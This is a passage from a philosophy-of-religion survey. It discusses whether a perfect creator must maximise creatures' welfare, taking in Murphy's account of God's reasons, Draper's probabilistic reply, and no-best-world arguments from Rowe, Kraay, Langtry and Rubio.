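If G is finite, adding God changes the worlds' scores but not their order, so B still comes first. If G is infinite, all three worlds tie, and an agent that maximises V may create any of them, or a world of nothing but misery. On Johnston's view, then, God maximises overall value, but only because he would do so whatever he created.

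By the same arithmetic, a person who prevents an assault adds nothing to an infinite total. Johnston accepts this and concludes that right action cannot consist in making reality better. But the arithmetic may equally be a reason to stop using the total. Someone who owns infinitely many books and receives another has a book she did not have before, even though the number she owns is no larger. If G is the same in every world, we can leave it out and compare what creatures gain and lose. Even if Johnston's argument shows that reality as a whole has no deficit for God to remove, Ann can still be better off in one world than in another.

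Johnston also thinks that his account of creation raises a new difficulty about evil. If God creates to show his goodness, and does so without defect, his creation should express him well. The material universe does not appear to do so. It consists mostly of empty space and lifeless matter, it went without life for billions of years, and life then developed through a long history of predation and mass extinction. Johnston responds by denying that God created the material universe directly. A believer who thinks God did will have to explain why it expresses him so poorly, even if God never aimed at anyone's welfare.

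### How much a creator would share

Cohoe thinks pressure to maximise may return once there are creatures who can share in God's goodness. He discusses Timothy O'Connor's reply to Johnston. O'Connor accepts that God inevitably creates something, that a creation without creatures in God's image would be deficient, and that God wants to make things better for the sentient creatures that exist. Cohoe points out that union with God is the best thing that could happen to such creatures. If God wants to make things better for them, it seems he has to do everything possible to bring each of them to full union and infinite happiness.

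O'Connor could say that God still has many choices, because there are infinitely many ways of reaching this result. Cohoe compares this to a diner who has to tip a waiter and can choose between many methods of payment, but has little freedom that matters.

Cohoe mentions some thinkers who welcome the conclusion. They are Origen and Gregory of Nyssa in the early Church, and the contemporary philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, who expects God to go on creating creatures who can love him and to bring every one of them to perfection. Aquinas set a much lower standard, that God gives each creature what its nature calls for. A mollusc should live where it can feed, grow and reproduce, and a universe of molluscs would meet the standard. But Aquinas also wrote that happiness in union with God has a kind of infinite dignity, because nothing can be better than God. Cohoe takes this to create the same pressure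 in Aquinas's system. The pressure is towards the best for each creature, not the highest total welfare, since it does not bear on how many creatures there should be.

One can resist it by denying that a creature's good, however great, obliges God to provide it. Murphy defends this denial.

### Murphy's account of God's reasons

In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Murphy considers the ethics of an absolutely perfect being, which he calls Anselmian after the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury. This being's ethics consists of the considerations it treats as reasons and the type of reason it takes each to be. Like Tucker, Murphy distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying reasons, but he sets no threshold of full goodness. On his view, God has only justifying reasons to improve a creature's life, however badly it is going. If God could raise Ann from level 2 to level 9 without losing anything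 else of value, it would be equally rational for him to raise her or to leave her at 2.

Duncan's (2018) review of Murphy's *God's Own Ethics* shows how surprising this view is. Duncan imagines finding a button that would rid the world of malaria with no bad side effects, and declining to press it because he doesn't wish to concern himself with malaria. Murphy agrees that every human being should care about the suffering of every other. But he holds that God is no less perfect for leaving malaria alone, even if the disease serves no greater good.

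Whether the being Murphy describes counts as a perfect agent depends on what "perfectly good" means. It is perfectly good in a formal sense, because it responds correctly to every reason it has, but it need not be good in the familiar sense, which involves favouring the welfare of others. Murphy avoids Mill's objection to a divine goodness unlike ours, because he says openly, in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love* (2018), that an ethics of perfect moral goodness is not the ethics of an absolutely perfect being.

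*God is Not Best-Acting* (Murphy 2022) starts from the claim that something's being good for Ann does not by itself give everybody a reason to promote it. People do have reasons to promote each other's good, but something has to explain why. Murphy goes through four traditional explanations and finds that each relies on a feature God does not have.

| Account | Why people must consider others' welfare | Why this does not reach God |
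|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | People are vulnerable and depend on cooperation | God is neither vulnerable nor dependent |
| Humean | People have feelings, such as sympathy, that do not come from reason alone | God has no such feelings |
| Aristotelian | Concern for others is part of excellence for members of the human kind | God does not belong to the human kind |
| Kantian | Each person is only one among others and cannot consistently give weight to his own suffering alone | God is not one person among others |

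The Kantian account looks the most likely to apply to God, because it appeals to consistency, which binds anything that reasons, but the version Murphy takes seriously does not apply to a being that cannot suffer. On that version, consistency requires each of us to regard other people's pain in the way we have to regard our own, and a being that cannot suffer has no such attitude to extend to others.

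So far, this gives us reason to doubt that God's reasons are like ours, but no reason to think that they are different. For the stronger conclusion, Murphy appeals to sovereignty. Wilson, in *Murphy’s Anselmian theism and the problem of evil* (2023), summarises the argument:

1. God has every perfection to the greatest degree.
2. Sovereignty is a perfection.
3. God's sovereignty would fall short of the greatest degree if he necessarily had requiring reasons to create or to promote creatures' welfare.
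4. Therefore God does not necessarily have such reasons.

Murphy defends step 3 by saying that sovereignty includes discretion, the freedom to choose what the world will be like. Each requiring reason reduces God's discretion. He also thinks that when we are unsure what is possible, we have some reason to favour the view that makes God greater.

Step 3 is open to question. Leibniz thought that an agent is most free when it acts on its own understanding of what is good, and such an agent loses nothing by having reasons it must act on. Mark Satta, in his 2018 review *God's Own Ethics*, points out that God also exercises discretion in deciding whether to create. If the decision to create someone includes a commitment to that person's welfare, God imposes the commitment on himself, and no creature forces him to act.

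### Intending evil and making use of it

In Murphy's account, God's one strict requirement is never to intend evil, whether as an end or as a means. An action succeeds when it brings about what the agent intended, so if an agent intended someone's suffering, that suffering would be part of the action's success. Murphy thinks this would be unfitting for a perfect being. The requirement comes from God's own holiness, so it does not give creatures a claim on him.

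God may foresee evils and make use of them without intending them. Murphy gives the example of a man who buys life insurance, who makes use of the fact that he will die but doesn't intend to die. Similarly, someone who drinks a large coffee late in the day may foresee a sleepless night and plan to use it for paperwork. Murphy suggests that, in evolution, God made use of the early deaths of animals to bring about rational creatures, but didn't intend those deaths.

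Swinburne finds this implausible, because God could have made rational creatures in some other way. If a man crosses a room by the one route that involves treading on your toes, when other routes are just as easy, you may suspect that he meant to tread on them. Murphy answers that we draw this conclusion about people because they have requiring reasons to avoid each other's toes. God has no such reasons, so we cannot infer what he intended from the route he took.

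The coffee drinker's case differs from evolution because his coffee would taste just as good if he slept well afterwards, whereas natural selection doesn't work unless some creatures die before others. Duncan thinks the distinction between intending and making use is too thin to support Murphy's claim. In his 2020 review, also called *God's Own Ethics*, Climenhaga develops the distinction by suggesting that God may have aimed at some good that had animal deaths as a side effect, and then used those deaths to bring about a further good. Murphy's defence depends on there being such an earlier good.

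The requirement rules out fewer worlds than one might expect. According to Wilson, Erik Wielenberg imagines a God who creates a few people with short, agonising lives in order to produce a beautiful visual display followed by a symphony. In his 2017 *Replies to Wielenberg, Irwin, and Draper*, Murphy considers whether God would have to create for the sake of some creature, which would exclude this case. But the critic can add an audience of creatures who enjoy the show. Wilson reports that Murphy mainly accepts that such a world may be possible, while insisting that God would need a good reason to create it and that the victims would owe God no allegiance. A welfare function could not express the requirement, because each person's welfare can be the same whether an evil is intended or only foreseen.

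Duncan also finds the requirement hard to reconcile with the argument from sovereignty. If God keeps his discretion despite having a strict reason not to intend harm to creatures, he could presumably keep it despite having a reason to help them. Murphy would say that the first reason comes from God's own goodness, while the second would come from the goodness of creatures. Duncan replies that indifference to evil seems as incompatible with holiness as intending it. Murphy could avoid the inconsistency by dropping the requirement, but he would then give up the only moral limit on what his God may do. That would bring him closer to Daniel Rubio's view that no norms bind God.

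### Consequentialism and the value of creatures

Satta complains that Murphy's survey of moral theories leaves out consequentialism and non-Aristotelian forms of virtue ethics. This is a serious omission, since consequentialists explain our reasons without appealing to human weakness or human nature. On their view, suffering makes the world worse and anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so, including God, who can prevent it more easily than anyone else.

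Murphy's 2022 paper addresses a closely related view, that rational creatures have intrinsic value and so every possible rational agent has a reason to promote their good. He calls this the best hope for his opponents. He objects that it is controversial, and especially implausible if God is the source of all creatures' goodness. He thinks it would be strange if goodness that comes from God could dictate what God does. As Climenhaga sums up the underlying picture, God brings about more good things by creating us, but not more goodness.

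Rubio (2025) answers this part of Murphy's case in *Intrinsically Good, God Created Them*. He rejects three arguments that creatures have no intrinsic value. The first assumes that goodness derived from something else cannot be intrinsic, the second assumes that a perfect God exhausts every possibility for goodness, and the third appeals to the fact that creatures might not have existed. The first assumption seems the easiest to doubt. A candle lit from another candle is itself hot. If goodness is like heat in this respect, creatures could get their value from God and still have it intrinsically.

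Satta also objects to Murphy that, even if creatures add nothing to God's goodness, a God who let good things fall far short of what they could be might be allowing goodness to be lost. Murphy can answer that if creation adds no goodness, its failure takes none away. This answer is consistent, but it implies that the ruin of every creature would be no loss overall, and many people will find the premise less credible once they see that implication.

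Jeff Jordan, another philosopher of religion, puts the objection in terms of rationality. A world with pointless suffering is worse than a similar world without it, and a perfectly rational being would not prefer the worse world unless something counted in its favour. Murphy replied in 2018 that suffering is bad because of what it does to the sufferer, so one has a reason to care about it only if one has a reason to care about the sufferer. In Murphy's view, God can fail to care about particular creatures without making any mistake. Koons takes a similar view of suffering but thinks God has a reason to help each existing creature. Murphy needs a separate argument against this, which the survey of moral theories is meant to provide. Anyone who finds it obvious that pointless suffering makes a world worse will regard that survey as incomplete.

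### Creators, parents and love

Some critics think that creating someone is a source of obligation. Swinburne compares God to a doctor, whose obligation to take care is stronger the more a patient's life depends on that doctor alone. Parents have strong duties to their children even though they are only a small part of the cause of their children's existence. God is the full cause of his creatures' existence, so his obligation to make their lives good should be much stronger. Satta likewise thinks that creating someone establishes a relationship that can give rise to duties.

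Murphy maintains that creation is purely causal, and that we have no good argument that causing a creature to exist gives God a new way of going wrong. He also replies to Swinburne that if God has a higher form of human goodness, it doesn't follow that God has more demanding versions of human duties. This fairly answers an argument from analogy, but it doesn't address the thought that parents owe their children something because they brought needy beings into the world, as God also did.

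A God who may ignore everyone's welfare might not seem worth obeying. Murphy accepts that an absolutely perfect being need not deserve people's allegiance, though he thinks it would always deserve worship. It can come to deserve allegiance by binding itself. For example, God could promise a life worth living on the whole to anyone who submits to his will. The promise would cover life after death too, so suffering on earth wouldn't break it.

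Jordan objects that a being could meet Murphy's conditions for allegiance without loving anyone. Murphy agrees that allegiance and love have different conditions. To love people, God must wish to benefit them, and he does not do so if a life worth living is out of their reach. Murphy thinks the promise is enough for both love and allegiance. Jordan replies that such love is conditional, since God gives it only to those who submit. Murphy's God need not love any human being, and if he does, he can choose among many forms of love. One would be what Robert Adams calls grace, which does not depend on what its object deserves. Marilyn Adams requires a good life for every person, which is much more than Murphy's God has to promise.

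### What we should expect to see

Murphy thinks his account rules out the argument from evil from the outset. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Draper argued that the pattern of pleasure and pain in the world is much less likely if God exists than if nobody, kind or cruel, is responsible for our condition. Murphy answers that nothing in God's nature disposes him to prevent suffering or to permit it, so we cannot say how likely the pattern is if God exists, and therefore cannot say that it is less likely than it would be under Draper's alternative.

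Draper (2017), in *Evil and the God of Abraham, Anselm, and Murphy*, replies that Murphy has confused two probabilities. Let O be the observed pattern of benefit and harm, T the claim that an absolutely perfect being exists, and M Murphy's hypothesis about its reasons. Murphy's account concerns the probability of O given both T and M, whereas Draper's argument concerns the probability of O given T. By the rules of probability,

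P(O|T) = P(M|T) × P(O|T and M) + P(not-M|T) × P(O|T and not-M).

Suppose that O has a probability of 0.2 if there is no God, 0.2 if there is a God of Murphy's kind, and 0.02 if there is a God who has requiring reasons to promote welfare. Someone who thinks Murphy is as likely to be right as wrong should set P(O|T), the probability of O if there is a God, at 0.11, so O is still evidence that there is no God. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Murphy is right should set it at 0.182, which makes O only weak evidence against God. Only someone who is certain that Murphy is right should set it at 0.2, in which case O is no evidence against God.

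These figures assume that O has a definite probability given T and M, which Murphy denies. If that probability could be anything between 0 and 1, someone undecided about Murphy can say only that P(O|T) lies between 0.01 and 0.51. That range includes 0.2, so Draper's comparison would no longer give a clear result. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether discretion leaves God's choices without any probability. Climenhaga doubts that it does, because a justifying reason may incline an agent towards an act without requiring it, and if God were equally inclined to every act open to him, one would expect them all to be equally probable.

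Murphy's position also undermines Swinburne's argument for God's existence, which appeals to features of the world that a good God would be likely to produce, such as free and rational creatures. If nobody can say what God would be likely to produce, this argument fails along with Draper's. Murphy accepts this and notes that Aquinas argued from very general facts, such as motion and order, without assuming that God would want to benefit creatures. Climenhaga goes further, arguing that such a view leaves us unable to say whether God exists at all. Murphy admitted in 2022 that he didn't know how best to answer this. He suggested that a choice with no objective probability may differ from one whose probability we merely don't know.

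### Permissible and possible choices

Wilson argues that Murphy's God would promote creatures' welfare even without a duty to do so. A man sitting alone in his office may wave his arms in the air, but nothing about doing so is good. Wilson would say that his reasons are merely permissive. A positive reason, by contrast, makes an action good in some way. Murphy seems to think that creatures' welfare gives God positive reasons, because he says that a fully rational being intends only what it judges to be good in some respect. Wilson's reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

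1. God has positive reasons to promote creatures' welfare.
2. God is perfectly free, so he has no desires except those that come from recognising his reasons.
3. Therefore his motives are as strong as his positive reasons.
4. An omnipotent and rational being does what it is most strongly motivated to do.
5. Therefore God promotes creatures' welfare unless other reasons count against it.

In the earlier example, God can raise Ann from level 2 to level 9 without losing anything else. Murphy says that God is permitted to leave her at 2. Wilson can agree that this would be permissible but deny that it is possible, since nothing in a perfectly free God could move him to do it.

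Murphy accepts the account of freedom in step 2, so he cannot say that God could prefer one option to another without a reason, and so leave Ann where she is. Wilson thinks Murphy's account would be better if it allowed such preferences, but Murphy regards perfect freedom as an uncontroversial attribute of God. God could not leave Ann where she is by choosing arbitrarily either. A hungry donkey can pick either of two equal bales of hay because it has as much reason to eat one as the other, but God has a reason to raise Ann and no reason to leave her.

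Step 3 is easier to challenge. The strength of a justifying reason may measure only how great a sacrifice it could make rational. It wouldn't follow that a stronger reason inclines an agent more strongly to act when the agent has nothing to lose either way. Murphy could then say that God sees the good in raising Ann and is free to act on it or not. But Murphy would still have to explain what happens when God does act on it, because a reason that doesn't incline an agent to act seems unable to move anyone.

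If Wilson is right, Murphy's argument shows that God has no duty to maximise welfare, but not that God would choose differently from an agent with that duty. A function that added up the strength of God's positive reasons might fit all his choices. But it would be a welfare function only if welfare alone gave God such reasons, and Wilson allows that beauty and God's own holiness may also matter, perhaps in ways we cannot compare with welfare.

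## Whether there is a best option to choose

An omnipotent agent may have no limit on the resources or space it can use to create a world. Every possible world can then have a level of welfare without any world having the highest level.

### Scores without a highest score

Suppose that the agent can create any one of the worlds w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and that the score of wₙ is n. The agent knows every score and can compare any two worlds. But wₙ₊₁ always scores higher than wₙ, so there is no best world for a maximising agent to choose, and neither more knowledge nor more power would help.

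The same thing can happen when the scores have a limit. Suppose instead that the score of wₙ is 10 − 1/n.

| World | Unbounded series (score n) | Bounded series (score 10 − 1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 9 |
| w₂ | 2 | 9.5 |
| w₁₀ | 10 | 9.9 |
| w₁₀₀ | 100 | 9.99 |
| Limit | None | 10, which no world reaches |

Neither series has a best world, but an agent loses far less by settling for a world in the bounded series. If it creates w₁₀₀ there, no other world in the series would have scored even 0.01 higher. In the unbounded series, whichever world it creates, it could have created one that scored a million higher. The bounded series would have a best world if the agent could also create one that scored exactly 10.

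Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, collects several reasons for thinking the value of worlds has no upper limit. Swinburne points out that a world would be better with a few more conscious beings who enjoyed it, as long as they lived far enough away not to disturb anyone. Bruce Reichenbach argues that we can always imagine one more unit of pleasure, happiness or virtue. George Schlesinger compares the desirability of a creature's condition to the whole numbers, which have no highest member.

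These arguments don't support every welfare function equally. Adding happy people can raise total welfare without limit, but it need not raise the average or the level of the worst-off person. The average and the minimum can rise without limit only if individual lives can improve without limit. If the best possible life had a welfare level of 100, a world in which everyone lived at that level would be best on the average and maximin functions, though not on the total. Brown and Nagasawa (2005), in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, offer reasons of both kinds. They see no logical limit on the number of sentient beings, and they think there may be none on how much pleasure a being can feel.

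Some philosophers still hold that there is a best world. Kraay, for example, proposes that it is a multiverse, but *In Defense of No Best World* argues that his proposal fails. If it does, and there is no other best world, critics and defenders of belief in God have to ask what a perfect agent would do instead of choosing the best.

### What "best" has to mean

Brown and Nagasawa study an argument that starts from the premise that a perfect creator would create the best possible world. This world is not the best, since it would have been better if someone had not stubbed a toe, so no perfect creator made it. They accept that the world could have been better. They question the principle that a perfect creator ought not to create a world that isn't the best, and they test it on two definitions of "best". Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y". Then, among the worlds the agent could create:

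- x is *strictly best* if x ≻ y for every other world y.
- x is *weakly best* if there is no world y such that y ≻ x.

They then describe three ways in which a best world could be missing.

| Case | Ranking | Strictly best | Weakly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | x and y are equally good and better than all the others | None | x and y |
| Cycle | x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x | None | None |
| Endless increase | w₂ ≻ w₁, w₃ ≻ w₂, and so on | None | None |

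If "best" means better than every alternative, the principle forbids the agent to create either of two worlds that tie for first place. That would be like forbidding someone to give to either of two famine charities because both would do equally well with the money. The critic should therefore use the weaker definition, which allows ties and is all that a maximiser needs.

In the cycle, there is no world the agent may create, even under the weaker definition. Brown and Nagasawa find this mildly implausible, but they allow that a critic can exclude cycles by requiring betterness to be transitive, so that if x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z. Any ranking by numerical scores is transitive. Transitivity doesn't exclude the endless increase, because a transitive ranking can go up forever.

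Brown and Nagasawa argue that the principle fails there too, using the example of a car whose steering has broken. The car is 50 metres from a person who can't move, and it will hit her unless the driver brakes while it is still more than 20 metres away. A defect in the brakes makes them less likely to fail the further the car has travelled. Whenever the driver brakes above 20 metres, braking slightly later would have given the person a better chance, so there is no best moment to brake. But it would be absurd to conclude that the driver ought not to brake at all, or that braking at 21 metres is wrong.

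The example is convincing, but it involves a bounded series. Suppose the chance of brake failure is 30 per cent at 50 metres, 1 per cent at 21 metres and 0.1 per cent at 20.1 metres. A driver who brakes at 21 metres could have reduced the danger by at most one percentage point. Her choice seems faultless partly because so little remained to gain. A creator facing an unbounded series always leaves more to gain than it has achieved, so it can't defend its choice this way. The example still shows that failing to choose the best isn't always a fault, so the principle fails as a general rule.

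Braking at 50 metres does seem wrong, but the reason can't be that a better distance was available, since one always is. Brown and Nagasawa think the reason must be that 50 metres falls below some threshold of what is good enough, and they suggest that a critic could instead make the same claim about the actual world.

### Rowe's principle

Rowe's argument needs no such threshold. He relies on what he calls Principle B: if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then there could be a being morally better than it. If there is no best world, the argument runs as follows:

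1. Whichever world an omnipotent and omniscient agent creates, it could have created a better one.
2. By Principle B, there could then be a being morally better than that agent.
3. There could not be a being morally better than a perfect agent.
4. Therefore no perfect agent creates a world.

If a world without creatures counts as a world, the agent can't avoid Rowe's argument by creating nothing, because it could have created something better. If such a world doesn't count, Rowe also needs the premise that a perfectly good agent must create. Almeida (2008), in *The Metaphysics of Perfect Beings*, reports that Rowe takes this premise from Kretzmann. Either way, Rowe can conclude that no perfect agent exists.

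He thinks the contradiction arises only when we combine the idea of God with the idea of ever-better worlds. A believer could therefore reply that there is a best world, but would then have to explain how the actual world could be it. Kraay (2010), in *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, notes that critics have built arguments for atheism on each of the three possible arrangements: a single best world, several unsurpassable worlds, and an endless hierarchy.

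Schlesinger tried to dismiss the problem by arguing that God has no duty to give a creature a life that couldn't be better, because doing so is impossible and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This answers the charge that God has broken a duty, but Rowe doesn't make that charge. He argues that a creator who has broken no duties could still be less good than another creator.

Rowe supports Principle B by appealing to the standards by which a creator chooses. Leftow (2005) sets out the reasoning in *No best world*. A creator picks a world only if it judges that world acceptable. A creator with higher standards could reject that world and create a better one, and its higher standards would be a sign of greater goodness. Leftow mentions that Philip Quinn used much the same considerations to reject perfect-being theism in favour of "pretty-impressive-being theism". J. Howard Sobel argued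 that God must create a best world, according to Reasonable Faith's *Sobel's Acid Bath for Theism*.

### From a better world to a better agent

Kraay divides Principle B into two steps, both of which hold only if other things are equal:

- From world to act: if the world that an agent creates could have been better, its act of creating could have been better.
- From act to agent: if its act of creating could have been better, the agent could have been better.

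Bruce Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, finds an ambiguity in Rowe's claim that a creator who passes over a better world "does less good" than it could. This may mean that the creator's act has worse consequences than another act would have had, or that the creator acts less well. If there is no best world, every possible act of creation has worse consequences than some other. This shows that the creator acts less well only if we judge acts entirely by their consequences, and most moral philosophers don't.

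Langtry holds that a perfect agent would create a best world if it could, but that if there is no best world, creating a better one need not be a morally better act. In *God and the Best* (Langtry 1996), he admits it may sound odd that an improvement should matter morally when there is a best world but not when there isn't. He answers that at most one of these situations is possible, and that it is risky to draw moral conclusions from impossible cases.

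That answer is less satisfying when applied to people, who could face choices of both kinds. A donor might let someone fill in a cheque for famine relief. Writing £50 is worse than writing £100 if the limit is £100, and it still seems worse if there is no limit. Langtry can accept this, because he needs only some pairs of worlds where choosing the better one isn't a better act. He thinks an agent facing an endless hierarchy should settle for a world that is good enough, so he can say that improvements stop making the act better only above that point.

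Thomas Morris instead disputes the inference that if a better act was possible, a better agent is possible. People can become better by doing good, but a perfect being has no moral potential left to fulfil, so a better act could not make it better. A lesser act would not reveal a flaw either, because failing to do one's best is a flaw only if there is a best to do. Kraay replies that Morris assumes that a perfect being is possible even without a best world, which is what Rowe's argument is meant to disprove. Kraay raises a similar objection to Langtry, who argued in 1996 that a perfect being by definition can't act better than it does. Believers reject Principle B because they think a perfect agent is possible, whereas Rowe uses the principle to argue that such an agent is impossible. Kraay calls this a stalemate, because neither side has given an independent reason for its starting point.

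An example about human beings could break the stalemate, because it can be judged without settling whether God is possible. Van Inwagen (2024) gives one in *Improvable Creations*, an essay honouring the philosopher Dean Zimmerman. Zimmerman's 2019 paper, *Resisting Rowe's No-Best-World Argument for Atheism*, examined Rowe's and Grover's defences of the argument so thoroughly that van Inwagen claims to add only the "very little" that remained to say.

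Van Inwagen imagines that the Devil lets a perfect mother, Susan, choose the probability that her son comes to a bad end, provided it is above zero. Whatever probability she picks, she could have picked a smaller one. Because someone might object that differences between tiny probabilities don't matter, he gives a second version, in which the Devil has already multiplied the danger by an enormous secret number and offers to divide it by any number Susan names. Since she doesn't know how great the danger is, a larger number is always better. Van Inwagen insists that Susan is still a perfect mother, whatever number she names. In his view, her perfection depends entirely on what she is like in herself, and the lack of a best number is a fact about her situation.

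He is right that Susan isn't at fault for failing to name the largest number. But if she named 2, we would doubt that she was a perfect mother, because her choice would suggest that she didn't care much about her son. A choice can reveal someone's character, and Rowe uses a creator's standards in this way. However, he also needs every better choice to reveal a better character, no matter how good the choices already are. It is hard to believe that a mother who divides the danger by a trillion and one loves her son more than a mother who divides it by a trillion.

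Leftow objects to both of Kraay's steps. He imagines two worlds without sentient creatures that are identical except that one has an extra grain of sand. Even if the extra grain makes that world slightly better, creating that world isn't more generous, since nobody receives the grain. A critic who measures worlds by welfare can disregard this example, because the grain doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

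Leftow's main objection concerns *moral luck*, which people have when things outside their control affect how much praise or blame they deserve. Suppose two equally generous people each try to give a friend in need a bag containing £1,000. One has cerebral palsy and loses control of the bag, and the wind scatters the money. The other succeeds, so she has a better record of generous acts, but she is no more generous. Leftow thinks God can have moral luck too if he gives creatures a kind of freedom that leaves their choices undetermined. Two equally good creators could then make the same decision and end up with worlds of different value, because creatures chose well in one and badly in the other.

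This explains how a better world could exist without a better creator. But van Inwagen shows that Rowe's argument can allow for chance. Suppose God decides only that one of a group of worlds will be actual and leaves to chance which one. We can then compare groups by their worst members. If there is no limit to how good worlds can be, God could have chosen a group with a better worst member. Luck explains why one world in the group came about, but not why God chose that group. Leftow himself says that God would take such a risk only if he could be satisfied with the worst possible result, so Rowe can ask why God was satisfied with that result and not a better one. Van Inwagen doesn't find this revised form of Principle B plausible either, but his objection is based on the example of Susan, not on luck.

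### Choosing at random above a threshold

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder proposed a way for a perfect creator to choose a world without expressing a preference for a less good one. As Kraay describes it, an omnipotent being called Jove first sets aside the worlds he considers unacceptable, such as those in which some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest from the worst upwards, starting at 1, and uses a random device to pick one. The table compares him with three other creators, the last of whom Kraay invented.

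| Creator | Method | World created |
|---|---|---|
| Jove | Random device | 777 |
| Juno | Random device | 999 |
| Thor | Picks a world directly | 888 |
| Odin | Adds one to the number on Jove's device | 778 |

Juno's world is better than Jove's, but only by luck, so she isn't a better being. Thor's world is better than Jove's but worse than Juno's. If Jove and Juno are equally good, creating a better world can't be enough to make Thor better than Jove. The Howard-Snyders also deny that Thor followed a better rule. If he had refused to create any world with a better alternative, he would have created nothing.

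Rowe answers that Thor is better because he isn't prepared to settle for world 777, whereas Jove would settle for any world from 1 upwards. The Howard-Snyders reply that Thor needs a reason for refusing the lower worlds. They think there are probably only finitely many reasonable standards for dividing acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones. If so, one standard is the highest, and we can suppose that Jove uses it. Thor's higher cut-off is then arbitrary and doesn't make him better.

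Kraay sees no reason to think there is a highest standard. One standard might rule out worlds with fewer than a million happy creatures, and a higher one might rule out worlds with fewer than two million. If worlds can improve without end because they can always contain more happy creatures, it seems that standards can rise without end for the same reason. He adds that Jove could be surpassed even if he did have the highest standard. Odin accepts the same worlds as Jove but always creates the next better one. A creator who went two worlds up would be better still, so Odin isn't perfect, but Jove isn't perfect either if Odin is better than him.

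Edward Wierenga tried to defend Jove by denying that there is a worst acceptable world. Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, illustrates this with acceptable worlds numbered 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which get ever closer to the boundary of the unacceptable without reaching it. Wherever Jove and Thor make their cut, each rejects infinitely many acceptable worlds, so Wierenga thinks both cuts are arbitrary and neither creator has the nobler standard. Kraay objects that this makes Jove no worse than Thor only by making Jove's standard arbitrary, which we would not expect of a perfect being.

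The proposal also has a mathematical difficulty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow Jove's device to give every acceptable world on an endless list the same chance, which is the natural way to imagine it working. The theory requires *countable additivity*, which means that the chance of getting one of a list of mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their separate chances, even if the list is endless. The device is certain to choose some world, so the chances must add up to 1. If every world has the same chance p, the sum is infinite when p is greater than zero and zero when p is zero, so no value of p works.

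Jove must therefore make some worlds more likely than others. If world n has a chance of 1/2ⁿ, for example, the chance of getting a world numbered above 10 is 1 in 1,024. Another creator could use the same chances but add a million to every result. Whatever chances Jove sets, there is some number that the result will almost certainly not exceed, and he could have made that number higher. By choosing the chances he decides how good a world to aim for, and Rowe's question about standards applies to that decision.

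Some mathematicians drop countable additivity, which allows every world to have a chance of zero even though one of them is certain to come up. This removes the bias, but the difficulty remains. Only 777 worlds rank no higher than Jove's result, and their combined chance is zero. As soon as he saw the number, Jove would know that a second draw would produce a better world with probability 1.

### A lottery with infinite expected value

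Someone who thinks, as Sobel did, that God must create the best might look for a best *plan* if there is no best world. The plan could be a mixed strategy, in which the agent assigns a probability to each world and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The expected value of such a plan is the sum of the worlds' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose wₙ is now worth 2ⁿ and the agent creates it with probability 1/2ⁿ.

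| World | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₂ | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₃ | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| wₙ | 2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 1 |

The contributions add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* states the usual rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, "if there is one". No plan has an expected value above infinity, so this plan appears to satisfy the rule and make the agent a maximiser after all.

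But the agent could easily improve the plan. It could lower the probability of w₁ from 1/2 to 1/4 and raise that of w₂ from 1/4 to 1/2. Or it could keep the original probabilities and always create the next world up, which would double the value of every outcome. The expected value is infinite in each case, so the rule ranks all three plans equally, even though each change makes better worlds more likely and has no drawback.

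Making a plan worse doesn't lower its ranking under the rule either. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, runs the lottery if it lands heads, and creates w₁ if it lands tails. Half of an infinite expected value is still infinite, so this plan also counts as maximising, even though it is more likely to produce the worst world on the list. If we instead rank plans by how likely they are to reach each level of value, the improved plans rank higher. But then every plan can be improved on, for the same reason that every world can.

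The outcome would disappoint the agent too. Every world the lottery can produce has a finite value, and half the time that value is only 2. Whatever the outcome, running the lottery again would have a higher expected value than the world the agent had.

### Rubio's paradox of creation

An agent who should always prefer something better may never act. Almeida describes an agent who can either create a world or exchange it for the next, better one in an endless series. If the agent always exchanges, it never creates anything. Almeida concludes that perfect rationality doesn't always require taking the better option.

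Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, uses a similar example from Frank Arntzenius and colleagues. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve eat as many as she likes. Each slice is worth having, but if she eats them all, God will expel her from paradise. Accepting the next slice is always better than refusing it, and yet accepting every slice leads to disaster. Rubio therefore doesn't assume that an agent must always take a better option. He uses three weaker norms:

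- *Non Imperm Dominated*: if an option is impermissible, any option that is sure to turn out worse is impermissible too.
- *No Worst*: it is impermissible to choose the worst available option, unless it is the only one.
- *Sen's α*: a permissible option remains permissible if we remove some of the other options.

He also assumes, as many believers do, that God exists necessarily, creates whatever world there is, and is essentially rational and good. On this view, a world that God would be wrong or irrational to create isn't really possible, so it isn't among God's options.

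Suppose that for every world there is a better one and a worse one, and that God may not create w₅.

1. By Non Imperm Dominated, God may not create any world worse than w₅ either. All these worlds are impossible, so they drop out of God's options.
2. The worst remaining option is w₆. By No Worst, God may not create it, so w₆ is impossible too.
3. The worst remaining option is now w₇, and the same reasoning applies to it.
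4. Repeating this step eliminates every world.

A world exists, so something in the argument must be wrong. Rubio also gives a shorter argument that replaces the repeated steps with Sen's α. Take any world w, and suppose God must choose between w and all the worlds better than it. Here w is the worst option, so it is impermissible by No Worst. By α, if w were permissible in the full choice, it would also be permissible in this smaller one. So w is impermissible in the full choice, and so is every other world.

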